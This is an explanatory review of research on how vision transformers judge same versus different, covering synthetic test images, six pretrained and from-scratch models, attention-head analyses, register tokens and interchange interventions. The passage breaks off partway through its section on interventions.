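# Perceptual and relational processing stages in vision transformers judging same versus different

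## What the two-stage claim says and why test scores cannot settle it

Same-different judgment means deciding whether two objects match. Three-month-old infants and honeybees can learn to do it, as Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. Some researchers regard it as a foundation for more abstract reasoning, because the answer depends on how the objects relate and very little on what they are. Neural networks had trouble with it for years, even when they could name the contents of photographs about as well as people do.

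Vision transformers, a family of image networks, can accurately judge whether objects are the same or different after the right training. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, looked inside several of these models and reported that some of the pretrained ones, but not all, work in two steps. Early layers build a description of each object in which shape and color can change separately, and later layers compare the objects. This claim is about how a model reaches its answer, so most of the work of testing it goes beyond measuring how often the answer is right.

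### How a vision transformer handles an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design then standard for text, to images with few changes. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with one matrix multiplication, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vector is called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Many models also add a classification token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers the information used for the final answer.

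The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the models that matter most here. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful description of this process in language models that also applies to vision transformers. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its output back in, so the vector at any depth is the original token plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore stop the model between two layers, inspect or edit the vector, and then run the remaining layers. The vector can also hold several kinds of information at once in different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions. In these models, a representation of shape and color is disentangled if the two lie along different directions, so that one can change the color without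 disturbing the shape.

Information moves between tokens only through attention heads. For each token *i*, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every token *j*, and these weights sum to 1. The head takes content vⱼ from each token, forms the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds a transformed version of rᵢ to the residual stream of token *i*. Each layer of these models has twelve heads working in parallel, followed by a component that processes each token separately. So if two objects sit in different patches, the model cannot compare them until attention has brought information about both to the same token, either directly or through other tokens such as background patches.

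A network starts with random weights. Pretraining adjusts them on a large, general collection of images before training on the task of interest. CLIP, a pretraining method from OpenAI, trains an image network alongside a text network so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. ImageNet pretraining uses category labels such as "barn owl". Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of images for one task. For example, Tartaglini and colleagues attached a simple classifier to each pretrained model and updated all the weights on same-different images. A from-scratch model skips pretraining and is trained only on the task.

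### The two tasks

In the discrimination task, the image shows two objects on a white background, and the right answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and color. An image with one red triangle near the top and another near the bottom is "same". If one of the triangles were blue, the image would be "different", although the shapes match.

The relational match-to-sample (RMTS) task uses four objects in two pairs, a display pair that is always in the top left corner and a sample pair somewhere else. The model must judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. If the display pair is a red triangle and a blue circle, and the sample pair is a green star and a yellow star, the correct answer is "same", because the objects in each pair differ. No object in one pair matches any in the other, so comparing objects across the pairs doesn't help. The pairs share only the relation "different",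 and a general solution has to determine each pair's relation before it can compare the two.

Psychologists have long used this task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to work by Premack in 1983 and reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not been shown to. Two-year-olds can do it with explicit symbolic help, though Lepori and colleagues cite studies in which children under six struggle. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) uses a version of the task to test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

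### The hypothesized procedure

For the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues wrote their hypothesis down as explicit steps:

1. Extract the shape and the color of the first object, then of the second.
2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colors.
3. Answer "same" if both comparisons match, and "different" otherwise.

For RMTS, the model would do all this for each pair, keep the result as an intermediate verdict, and then add a step:

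4. Compare the two verdicts, and answer "same" if they agree.

The model first extracts each object's features in a perceptual stage, where tokens exchange information mostly within one object. It then compares the objects in a relational stage, where information passes between them.

The two-stage claim combines several claims that need separate evidence, because one can be true while another is false. A network might process each object by itself, store "red triangle" as a single indivisible code, and then check whether two codes are equal. It would have two stages but no separate representation of color to edit. Another network might represent shape and color separately but compare them correctly only for shapes and colors that appeared in its training data.

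### Equal scores from unequal procedures

The objects in the main experiments combine 16 shapes and 16 colors, which makes 256 combinations. A program could store a list of the 256 matching pairs (red triangle with red triangle, and so on) and answer "different" to any pair not on the list. It would be right on every image made from these objects, and so would a program that compares shapes and colors. The two programs would give different answers only for an image with two copies of an unlisted object, such as a purple spiral, where the first would answer "different" and the second "same".

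Researchers test models on new objects to detect shortcuts, but each test detects only the shortcut it was designed for. A program with one list of 16 matching shapes and another of 16 matching colors will handle every new combination of them but fail on a color that isn't on its list.

For RMTS there is a worse case. Take the simplest version, which Geiger and colleagues analyze as a small circuit: each object is one of two kinds, call them 0 and 1. The circuit checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and checks whether the results agree. A rival program just counts how many of the four objects are of kind 1 and answers "same" if the count is even. The two agree on all 16 possible inputs, and the rival never forms a verdict on either pair. No test score can separate them, because there is no input on which they differ. (The counting trick stops working once there are more than two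 kinds of object.)

Real models show the milder version of the problem. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP vision transformer on colored, textured shapes and another on plain black squiggles. On new colored shapes, the first scored 100% and the second 99.1%, so they seemed to have learned the same skill. On squiggles, the first scored 50.0%, which is chance, and the second 99.6%. A misplaced decision threshold explains part of such failures. But the researchers also found that vision transformers tend to compare color or texture when they can, and learn to compare shape only when the training images offer no other cue. CLIP pretraining weakens this preference.

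Tong and Pehlevan (2025) support this point mathematically in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, using much smaller networks. They vary "richness", a measure of how much a network's internal representations change during training. Rich networks approach a solution that can be written by hand with four hidden units, two that respond to the sum of the input vectors and two that respond to their difference. When the inputs are identical, the difference units cancel to zero and the sum units make the output "same". When the inputs differ, a large weight on the difference units almost always makes the output "different". Lazy networks, at the other end of the scale, mostly keep the representations they started with. They can also solve the task, but only after seeing many more distinct objects, and their accuracy depends on irrelevant details such as the length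 of the input vectors. Tong and Pehlevan call the rich solution conceptual and the lazy one perceptual, terms taken from a dispute over whether animals that pass same-different tests have a concept of sameness or merely react to how varied the display looks.

Their result also shows that behavior is useful evidence, since we can tell a rich network from a lazy one by how much training it needs, without examining its internals. This is harder for large pretrained models. Lepori and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see what the pretraining data contained, so a supposedly new object may not be new to the model. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the model may have represented the objects badly or compared them badly.

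Looking inside a network helps only if there is a standard for what counts as finding the procedure. Geiger and colleagues propose a causal one. A network implements a procedure if its states can be translated into the procedure's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, if we force the part of the network that represents "the second pair matches" to the opposite value, the network's output should change just as the procedure predicts. Being able to read the verdict off the network's internal state is not enough, since the network may carry that information and never use it. Interchange interventions apply this standard by replacing part of the internal state on one image with the corresponding part from another. If the translation can be complicated enough, a great many systems would count as implementing a great many procedures, and Geiger and colleagues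 leave open exactly which translations to allow. Most work on neural networks permits only linear ones, such as a rotation of the vector space.

### Early failures and later successes

The two-stage idea comes partly from a negative result about convolutional networks, an older type of image network that slides small learned filters across the picture. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine of these networks on each of 23 visual puzzles. Every puzzle about spatial layout was easier than the same-different puzzles were as a group, and on some same-different puzzles accuracy stayed near chance after a million training examples.

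 Accuracy was uniformly lower on the same-different puzzles than on the spatial ones.

Kim and colleagues then used the same set of images for two tasks, so that differences between the images could not explain the results. In one task, the networks judged whether two patterns matched. In the other, they judged whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other. The networks learned the layout task immediately in every run, but once the images were wider than 60 pixels, more than half of the runs on the matching task never started to learn. Making the patterns larger, which allows far more possible objects, did not have this effect. Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks were learning "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one image region from another, with a separate filter for each arrangement of the two objects. Such a network does not need to memorize particular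 objects, but it also has no general rule. This was a working hypothesis based on learning curves, and they did not observe the templates in the filters.

Two further experiments in the same study bear on the two-stage claim. In the first, a relation network, which is designed to compare parts of an image, reached about 90% accuracy in training on colored shapes. It stayed at chance on a new color-shape combination, even though both the color and the shape had appeared separately in training. In the second, the researchers split each image so that each object went through its own channel before a classifier received both. This network learned the matching task easily at every image size, so comparing the objects was not hard once they were separated. Kim and colleagues suspected that feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory separate objects in brains, and that purely feedforward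 networks would lack this ability.

Later work weakened the pessimism. According to Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), Christina Funke and Judy Borowski got above 90% in 2020 by using a network with 50 layers instead of six, but a year later Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced such networks from near perfect to barely above chance. Tartaglini and colleagues then showed that some pretrained vision transformers generalize the relation to quite different kinds of objects, while models trained from scratch stayed at chance on the squiggles.

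Even convolutional networks can do better with a different training method. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) took the architectures that Kim and colleagues had used and trained them on ten types of shape. Ordinary training left them near chance on most types. In meta-learning, the network trains briefly on a few labeled images and is tested on different images of the same type, and its starting weights are then adjusted so that the brief training would have helped more. A six-layer network trained this way on the same data scored about 95% on most shape types held out of training, and less on arrows, lines and scrambled figures. So the architecture alone did not explain the earlier failures. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the networks have acquired an abstract version of the relation. They may well be right,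 but their evidence is again a set of test scores, which does not show what the networks compute.

### What the tests have to answer

For vision transformers, the two-stage claim breaks down into four questions.

- **Are there stages?** Attention should stay mostly within objects in early layers and pass between them later. A model that mixes the two throughout may still answer correctly, but it does not fit the claim.
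- **What does the perceptual stage store?** If shape and color are separate, replacing one object's color inside the model should change the answer as the procedure predicts and leave shape alone.
- **Does the comparison depend on the particular objects?** A general comparison should still work when the stored shape or color is one that the model never met. In RMTS, the verdict "same" should look alike inside the model whichever objects produced it.
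- **Does a fault in either stage predict failure on new images?** Models with poorly separated codes, or with no clear relational stage, should generalize worse, and training in the missing part should help. If neither holds, the two stages might describe the models accurately and still be of little use for diagnosing them.

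## Making the test images and training the models

To answer these questions, researchers need images in which they know every object's shape, color and position and can change each one independently. Photographs rarely allow this, so Lepori and colleagues generated their own images. They then trained six vision transformers on them, five pretrained in different ways and one not pretrained.

### Objects that match without being identical

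The 256 objects include every combination of the 16 shapes and 16 colors, so knowing an object's shape doesn't help predict its color. Every edit to an object's shape or color inside the model also has matching images. For example, if someone changes a red triangle to blue, they can compare the result with images of blue triangles.

In their earlier study, Tartaglini and colleagues counted two objects as the same only if they matched pixel for pixel. They noted that a model could pass by comparing small groups of pixels or even single ones. Lepori and colleagues added noise to prevent this. Each color consists of three bell curves, one for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values. For the color red, these center on 233, 30 and 90 (on a scale from 0 to 255), with a standard deviation of 10. The program samples every pixel anew for each image, so only about one in 45,000 pairs of red pixels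 matches exactly in all three values.

Even with the noise, a few pixels from each object are enough to tell red from blue, so a model could compare colors and ignore shapes. Each object shares its color with 15 of the other 255 objects, or 1 in 17. If the program draws the "different" pairs evenly, such a model would misjudge 1 in 17 "different" images and no "same" ones, scoring about 97.1%. A model that compared only shapes would get the same score.

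This still improves on the colored shapes that Tartaglini and colleagues used, where "different" objects always differed in shape, color and texture. A model could judge every one of those pairs correctly by comparing colors alone, and their vision transformer trained from scratch seems to have done roughly that. When they later showed it pairs that matched only in color, it answered "same" 86% of the time.

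Random placement also discourages the model from learning a separate template for each arrangement of the two objects, a shortcut Kim and colleagues suspected in convolutional networks. A model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels divides the image into 49 patches, giving 1,176 pairs of positions. If all are equally likely, each pair appears only about five times in the training set. The program also shifts each object by a few pixels within its patches. Without this jitter, two matching objects would sit at the same point in their patches, and the model could compare the patches pixel by pixel, allowing for some noise.

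The training, validation and test sets contain 6,400 images each, half "same" and half "different", so a model that gives one answer every time scores 50%. Every object appears in at least one pair, and all the selected pairs appear equally often, which limits how much a model can gain from how common an object is.

Models could still memorize the answers, because the training, validation and test sets all use the same 256 objects. Tartaglini and colleagues had used different objects in each set, with 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing. A high test score on the newer images shows that a model can handle new pictures of familiar objects, which it could do by storing a list of the 256 matching pairs. To check for memorization, Lepori and colleagues used other images, including a training set with only 32 of the shape-color combinations and a photorealistic test set.

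### Fitting the objects to the patch grid

The most important choice is patch alignment, which means that objects never straddle the model's patch grid arbitrarily. In ViT-B/32, where "B" stands for the base size and 32 is the patch width in pixels, each object is about 28 pixels wide and lies within a single patch. In ViT-B/16, an object of the same size lies within a square block of four patches. DINOv2, one of the pretrained models, has 14-pixel patches, so its objects are reduced to about 21 pixels and also lie within four patches.

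Alignment makes the later experiments possible. To perform an interchange intervention on one object, the researchers must know which tokens hold that object, and no token may hold parts of two objects. Lepori and colleagues took these methods from research on language models, where the input already comes in meaningful pieces such as words. Measuring attention within and between objects also requires each token to belong clearly to one object or to the background.

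A drawback is that real objects do not line up with the patch grid. The edge of a cup can run through the middle of a patch, and the token for that patch then starts out with a mixture of cup and table. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using images of colored grids. They froze the image-processing parts of two vision-language models and trained a small network to recover the color of every cell from their output. When each cell coincided with one patch, the network recovered the colors perfectly for both models. On finer grids, it was most accurate for cells well inside a patch, less accurate for cells touching a patch boundary, and least accurate for cells split by a boundary. These cells were narrower than a patch, though, and the effect is probably smaller for an object that covers several patches.

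A second result also suggests a modest effect. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the patch grid in four positions, half a patch apart, and averaged the outputs. This improved the labeling of image regions by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points on a standard overlap score, without retraining. On one set of street scenes, averaging over ordinary shifts of the image gave about half the improvement.

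Alignment and a white background also remove a task that a perceptual stage would have in ordinary vision, working out which patches belong together. In ViT-B/32, one token holds the whole object from the start, so there is nothing to group. ViT-B/16 has to combine four tokens, but none of them contains part of anything else. Good results on these images are therefore weak evidence that a model can assemble objects in a cluttered scene.

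### Arranging two pairs in one image

The RMTS images use the same objects, noise, jitter and alignment. The display pair always appears in the top left corner to indicate which objects belong together. Without a cue like this, four scattered objects could be paired in three ways, and the question would have no definite answer. But because only the sample pair moves, a model could learn a special procedure for the corner.

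Half of the images are "same" and half are "different". Half of the "same" images contain two matching pairs and the other half contain two non-matching pairs, while every "different" image contains one of each. A model that used only one pair would therefore score 50%.

Other versions of the task test for different shortcuts. For instance, *Matching Object or Relation?* gives a vision-language model several separate images. One option reuses the original objects but breaks their pattern, so matching objects and matching relations lead to different answers.

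### Six models and one training recipe

All six models have the base size. CLIP's pretraining used 400 million images, and the ImageNet model's used 14.2 million. Three others learned from images without captions or labels:

- **DINO** (1.28 million images) trains a network to agree with a slowly changing copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same picture.
- **DINOv2** (142 million images) adds a second objective, in which the network has to predict the copy's internal description of patches that are hidden from it.
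- **MAE**, or masked autoencoder (1.28 million images), hides patches and trains the network to reconstruct their pixels.

The sixth model was trained from scratch. The six models cover a useful range, but comparing them is not a controlled experiment. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on by far the most images, and with objectives that none of the others shared. Any advantage they have could come from the number of images, the kind of images, or the objectives.

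The list also reflects what was available in 2024. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a successor with 6.7 billion parameters, against 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2, mainly on a curated set of 1,689 million images. Findings about the older models may not carry over to the newer ones. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, studied how these models represent written words. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the name of a country's capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name in 60% of cases, compared with at most 2% in the DINOv2 models. The base-size DINOv3 scored zero, however, so the newer training method did not produce this ability at the size that Lepori and colleagues studied.

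They fine-tuned every model for 200 passes over the training images with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was one millionth. They tried two schedules for lowering this rate, kept the model with the best validation accuracy, and measured its accuracy on the test set.

Using the same training recipe for every model makes the pretrained models easier to compare, but it may be unfair to the model trained from scratch. Such a low learning rate suits weights that need only small corrections, and random weights must change much more. Tartaglini and colleagues tried five learning rates for each kind of model, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. The meta-learning results of Gupta and colleagues are another reason for caution, because in their experiments the training method alone made the difference between failure and success.

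### What the scores can and cannot separate

With all 256 objects in the training set, Lepori and colleagues obtained these test accuracies. Chance is 50% on both tasks.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images (millions) | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% |
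| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| None (from scratch) | none | 80.5% | 50.1% |

All five pretrained models score within four points of each other on discrimination, and some of those gaps may be due to chance. Lepori and colleagues report no error bars. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated each of their training runs five times, and even for their best type of model, one run in five did substantially worse than the others on new kinds of objects.

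A model could score 97.1% by comparing only colors. DINO scores below that, the ImageNet model about the same, and MAE slightly above. A score of 97% or 98% is therefore weak evidence that a model compares both shape and color. These three models may still use shape, since their mistakes may be quite different from those of a color-only rule. Only CLIP and DINOv2 make far fewer errors than that rule would.

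The pretrained models' accuracies on RMTS span more than ten points. Part of this spread comes from errors in judging the individual pairs. Suppose a model judges each pair correctly with probability *a*, the same as its discrimination accuracy, and its errors on the two pairs are independent. It gets the RMTS answer right when both judgments are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For CLIP and DINOv2, this formula predicts 98.6% and 99.0%, within a point of their actual scores. For MAE, DINO and the ImageNet model, it predicts 96.1%, 91.6% and 95.1%, which is about three to six points too high.

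These three models seem to have some difficulty with RMTS that does not show up in their discrimination scores. They might judge pairs less accurately when four objects are present, or they might judge the pairs well but fail to compare the two judgments. The number of pretraining images does not fully explain the results, because MAE beat the ImageNet model on both tasks with less than a tenth as many.

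The from-scratch model failed in two ways. On discrimination, it reached 95.9% on its training images but only 80.5% on the test images, so much of what it had learned did not transfer even to new pictures of the same objects. On RMTS, it scored 49.2% on the training images themselves. It had not learned the task, so we cannot use this result to judge how well a learned solution would generalize. The architecture can learn the task, since the same network later did so when Lepori and colleagues added extra terms to the training objective.

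CLIP and DINOv2 had the most similar scores of any pair, within 0.2 points of each other on both tasks. But on the photorealistic images, CLIP still did well while DINOv2 performed at chance.

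## Locating the stages from where attention goes

We can learn little from test accuracy about what happens inside CLIP and DINOv2. Information passes between objects only through attention heads, so Lepori and colleagues measured, for every head in every layer, how much of an object's attention stays within the object and where the rest goes.

### Scoring a head

Each attention head in a model was scored on 1,000 images, 500 "same" and 500 "different". For each object in an image, the measure is the share of the head's attention that goes from the object's tokens to patches outside the object, ignoring the classification token. The head's score for the image is the larger of the two objects' shares, and its final score is the average over all images. Heads with scores near 0 are called "local", and those with scores near 1 are called "global".

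In an invented example, a triangle and a circle cover four tokens each. In one head, the triangle's tokens send 10%, 20%, 10% and 20% of their attention outside the triangle, an average of 15%. The circle's tokens send 30%, 40%, 30% and 40% outside the circle, an average of 35%. The head's score on this image is the larger average, 0.35. If it scores 0.25 and 0.30 on two other images, its average over the three is 0.30, so it is fairly local.

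Low scores are more informative than high ones. In ViT-B/16, a head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would send 192/196 of it, or 98%, outside any one object. It would score 0.98 without comparing anything. So Lepori and colleagues also split the attention of object tokens by destination:

- **within the object**, to tokens of the same object;
- **to the partner**, the object it has to be compared with;
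- **to the other pair**, which exists only in RMTS;
- **to the background**, the patches that contain no object.

The curves show, for each layer, the highest value that any of the twelve heads reached for each destination, so a peak may come from a single head. A separate map of all the head scores better shows what a typical head does.

### The order of the layers in CLIP

Lepori and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 3 is the fourth of twelve. In the CLIP B/16 model trained on discrimination, the heads are mostly local in the first half of the network and mostly global in the second. Attention within the object peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object rises steadily and peaks at layer 6, where the heads become mostly global. Attention to the background starts to grow around layer 4 and peaks at layer 10.

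In RMTS, attention within the object again peaks at layer 3, and attention to the partner peaks at layer 5. Attention to the other pair peaks next, followed by attention to the background. The hypothesized procedure requires this order.

The shift from local to global attention is less surprising, because Raghu and colleagues reported in 2021 that attention in vision transformers tends to move from nearby patches to distant ones in deeper layers. The patches of an object are next to each other, so a model with this tendency would also look local and then global here. The peaks in attention to the partner and the other pair are better evidence for the stages, because a tendency to attend to distant patches would mostly lead to the background.

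Attention in CLIP B/32 peaks in the same layers, although its attention within the object stays high for longer. But with one token per object, attention within the object is just a token attending to itself.

The order also holds on very different images. Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 photorealistic scenes with two objects on a table, sometimes rotated or partly hidden. CLIP's peaks stayed at layers 3, 6 and 10, and it judged 93.9% of the scenes correctly without further training. DINOv2 also showed two stages, somewhat more loosely, but scored 48.0%, so attention can follow roughly the right order even when a model gets the comparison wrong.

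### Four heads on one image

To get a more concrete picture, Lepori and colleagues examined four CLIP heads, chosen at random from different stages, on a single discrimination image.

In layer 1, head 5 links the tokens within each object from left to right, and other heads do the same from right to left or from top to bottom. In head 9 of layer 5, each token attends to all the tokens of its own object. In head 11 of layer 6, the tokens of one object attend to those of the other. Head 6 of layer 10 is harder to interpret. Lepori and colleagues suggest that object and background tokens are storing information by then, possibly the answer.

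The attention patterns in the first three heads are fairly clear. It takes more interpretation to say that head 5 makes "low-level comparisons", or that by layer 5 the four tokens have merged into a representation of the whole object. The account of the last head is the most speculative, because the published map covers only the eight object tokens, not the background. For the model trained from scratch, the maps of four heads in the same layers show no patterns as clear.

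### The same measurement in the other models

The pretrained models differ much more in their attention than in their discrimination scores. The table lists the layers where attention to each destination peaks.

| Model | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | object (3), partner (6), background (10) | object (3), partner (5), other pair, background |
| DINOv2 | object (3), partner, background | object (3), partner (8), other pair (11); background high throughout |
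| ImageNet labels | loosely two stages | loosely two stages |
| DINO | local and global mixed | local and global mixed |
| MAE | local and global mixed | local and global mixed |
| From scratch | almost no local heads | did not learn the task |

The DINOv2 entries leave out layer 0, where attention to every destination spikes. DINOv2 was pretrained on images 518 pixels wide, so its position vectors have to be interpolated for images 224 pixels wide. Lepori and colleagues think the spike may be an artifact of this interpolation.

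MAE fits the two-stage claim poorly. It scores 98.0% on discrimination without showing clear stages, and it beats the ImageNet model, which shows them loosely, on both tasks. Even comparing only colors would require combining information from both objects, so MAE must do this somewhere, but not in separate layers that this measure can detect. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data determines which models show the stages.

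A model can therefore score high on these images without clear stages in its attention, and the photorealistic test shows that clear stages do not guarantee generalization. The stages may still correctly describe how CLIP solves the task.

### Why attention moves to the background

After layer 6, nearly all attention from CLIP's object tokens goes to blank white patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model uses these patches as registers, to store information about the whole image. The idea comes from Timothée Darcet and colleagues, who found that large vision transformers produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in uninformative regions. These "outlier" tokens held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. When the researchers trained models with a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, the outliers disappeared from the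 image.

Later work makes this plausible for CLIP. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP B/16, an openly released model of the same design. Its outliers appear after layer 6, about where attention moves to the background in the same-different model, and fewer than ten neurons drive them. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy at naming objects by about 20%. Moving their activity to an added blank token left accuracy unchanged, so the model's accuracy depends on the outliers but not on where they are.

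The case is weaker for DINOv2, even though its attention to the background is high throughout RMTS. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet's analyses on more models. They found outliers in the base-size OpenCLIP but none in DINO or the base-size DINOv2, the size used in the same-different experiments. They also found that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a long vector. DINOv2 might therefore store information in ordinary background tokens, but the research on outliers is poor evidence that it does.

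A token may also receive attention simply because a head's attention must go somewhere, even when the head has nothing to contribute. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "sink", meaning a token that draws attention from many others. One kind passes on a vector close to zero, which effectively switches the head off. The other adds roughly the same substantial vector to every token that attends to it. The two look alike on an attention map, and the largest DINOv2 model contains both.

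Fesser and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of sink by intervening on them. Zeroing what the first kind passes on changed the final patch representations very little, while zeroing the second kind changed them a lot. Replacing the second kind's vector with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. In the heads they tested, these sinks therefore seem to contribute much the same thing whatever the image shows. That would make them little use for storing a same-different verdict, which changes from image to image, although a model fine-tuned on same-different images might behave differently.

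Two other studies complicate the storage idea. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues removed the five most active features from outlier tokens in a small DINOv2 model. This lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for trained registers in a sister model. They link the outliers to texture and background, but they defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the longest vectors, and Baxevanakis and colleagues report that this small model has no real outliers. Removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the five most active, so the result is weak evidence about which features matter.

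*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) offers a different account, "lazy aggregation", in which models trained only on whole-image labels spread information about the foreground into the background from the start of training. Same-different training also gives one label per image, so the background tokens could contain object information even if the model hasn't learned to use them as a workspace.

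Lepori and colleagues' curves are also limited as evidence for the storage hypothesis because they measure how much the object tokens attend to the background. To store information about the objects, background tokens would have to attend to the object tokens, and the curves don't track attention in that direction. A more direct test would be to take the background tokens from a "same" image after layer 6, put them into a "different" image, and see whether the answer changes.

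### What attention maps leave out

An attention map shows where a head attends, but not what information it passes on. A head that attends between two objects could be carrying their colors, their positions or almost nothing.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines where attention heads attend separately from what information they pass on, in eight pretrained vision transformers. In the selected heads, the computation that directs attention was best for telling one zebra from another, while the information they passed on was better for identifying both as zebras. An attention map could therefore show a head distinguishing two objects even when the information it passes on is mainly about what they have in common.

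The same study shows a limitation of the local-global score. Patches of the same object often attend to the same region of the image, and this was usually a better sign that they belonged together than whether they attended to each other. That region can lie outside the object, so a head could process the object as a unit and still score as global. In MAE, the heads that best separated objects were in the last layers, so its object processing may be more organized than its mixed map suggests. However, the study used photographs and a model with no same-different training.

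Even a correctly read attention map does not show that the model's answer depends on that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier evidence for this. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention patterns could give identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing some with low attention could be disastrous.

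Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked heads in a vision-language model by how much attention they sent to a relevant part of an image and kept the top 100. When they averaged over a different set of reading tokens, typically only about half of the list stayed the same. For some lists, preventing the heads from attending to the image hurt the model's performance far more than doing the same to random heads from the same layers. Lists based on the last token of the question did no better than random heads. For every list, forcing the heads to attend to a chosen region changed the answers no more reliably than doing the same to random heads.

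Lepori and colleagues had to make similar choices, and they scored the attention of object tokens but left out attention from the classification token. Their maps are useful for choosing which layers to test further, but the role of a single head, such as head 11 in layer 6, is still a hypothesis until someone disables it and compares the effect with that of disabling other heads in the same layer.

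### Tracing circuits instead

Newer methods try to find which connections between a vision transformer's components affect its output. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues start with a photograph and a copy with the main object erased. They replace each connection's signal from the photograph with its signal from the copy, one connection at a time, and drop the connection if the score for the right class barely changes. In a base-size model trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on that class.

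Żukowska and colleagues tested this method on image classification, but same-different images seem well suited to it, because changing one object's color turns a "same" image into a "different" one and leaves almost everything else alone. However, the method's connections run between heads and layers, not between patches, so a circuit alone would not show whether information had passed from one object to the other. Repeated runs also produced different circuits for the same class, sharing roughly 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has several overlapping ways of doing the same thing. If so, there may be no single set of comparison heads to list.

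Another approach traces features, which are directions in the model's internal state that people can label. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP and DINOv2 recognize abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face with flames. They built an approximation from labeled features and used it to replace the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Then they traced the output backward, dividing credit for it among the features that contributed.

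Perceptual features such as color and simple shapes came first, and object-like features such as "fire" or "face" tended to precede the abstract ones. The features with the most credit also had a causal role. In CLIP, adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the credit cut the probability of the correct label to about a seventh, while adding the same noise to random features had very little effect.

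Ding and colleagues' results fit the idea that perception comes first, but they do not support a sharp boundary between the stages. Perceptual features had the largest share in every layer, and the shares of object-like and abstract features rose gradually. Lepori and colleagues, by contrast, saw an abrupt change in attention around layer 6. Both results can be right, because a model could start attending to the other object quite suddenly while the information it carries changes slowly. The tasks also differ, and Ding and colleagues averaged each feature over all patches, which discards the differences between objects.

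Feature tracing often leaves attention patterns unexplained. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds every attention pattern fixed at its values for the input under study. This makes it possible to calculate how much one feature contributes to another, but not to explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. In a same-different model, such a trace might follow a color feature from one object to the answer without explaining how the later heads attend to the correct object for comparison.

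## Testing whether shape and color are stored separately

In the early layers of CLIP, attention stays mostly within each object. To test whether the object's tokens then store shape and color along different directions, Lepori and colleagues changed one of these properties inside the model and checked whether the answer changed as it should.

### Exchanging part of the internal state

An interchange intervention uses a base image, which the model has to judge, and a source image, which supplies the replacement values. The researcher runs the model on the source image and saves the internal state at some layer. The researcher then runs the model on the base image, overwrites part of the state at the same layer with the saved values, and runs the remaining layers.

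Suppose the base image shows a red triangle and a blue triangle, so the correct answer is "different". If we replace the red triangle's color with blue from a source image, the procedure under test, which compares shapes and colors, should now answer "same". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the model gives the same answer as the procedure. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score on every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and on the procedure.

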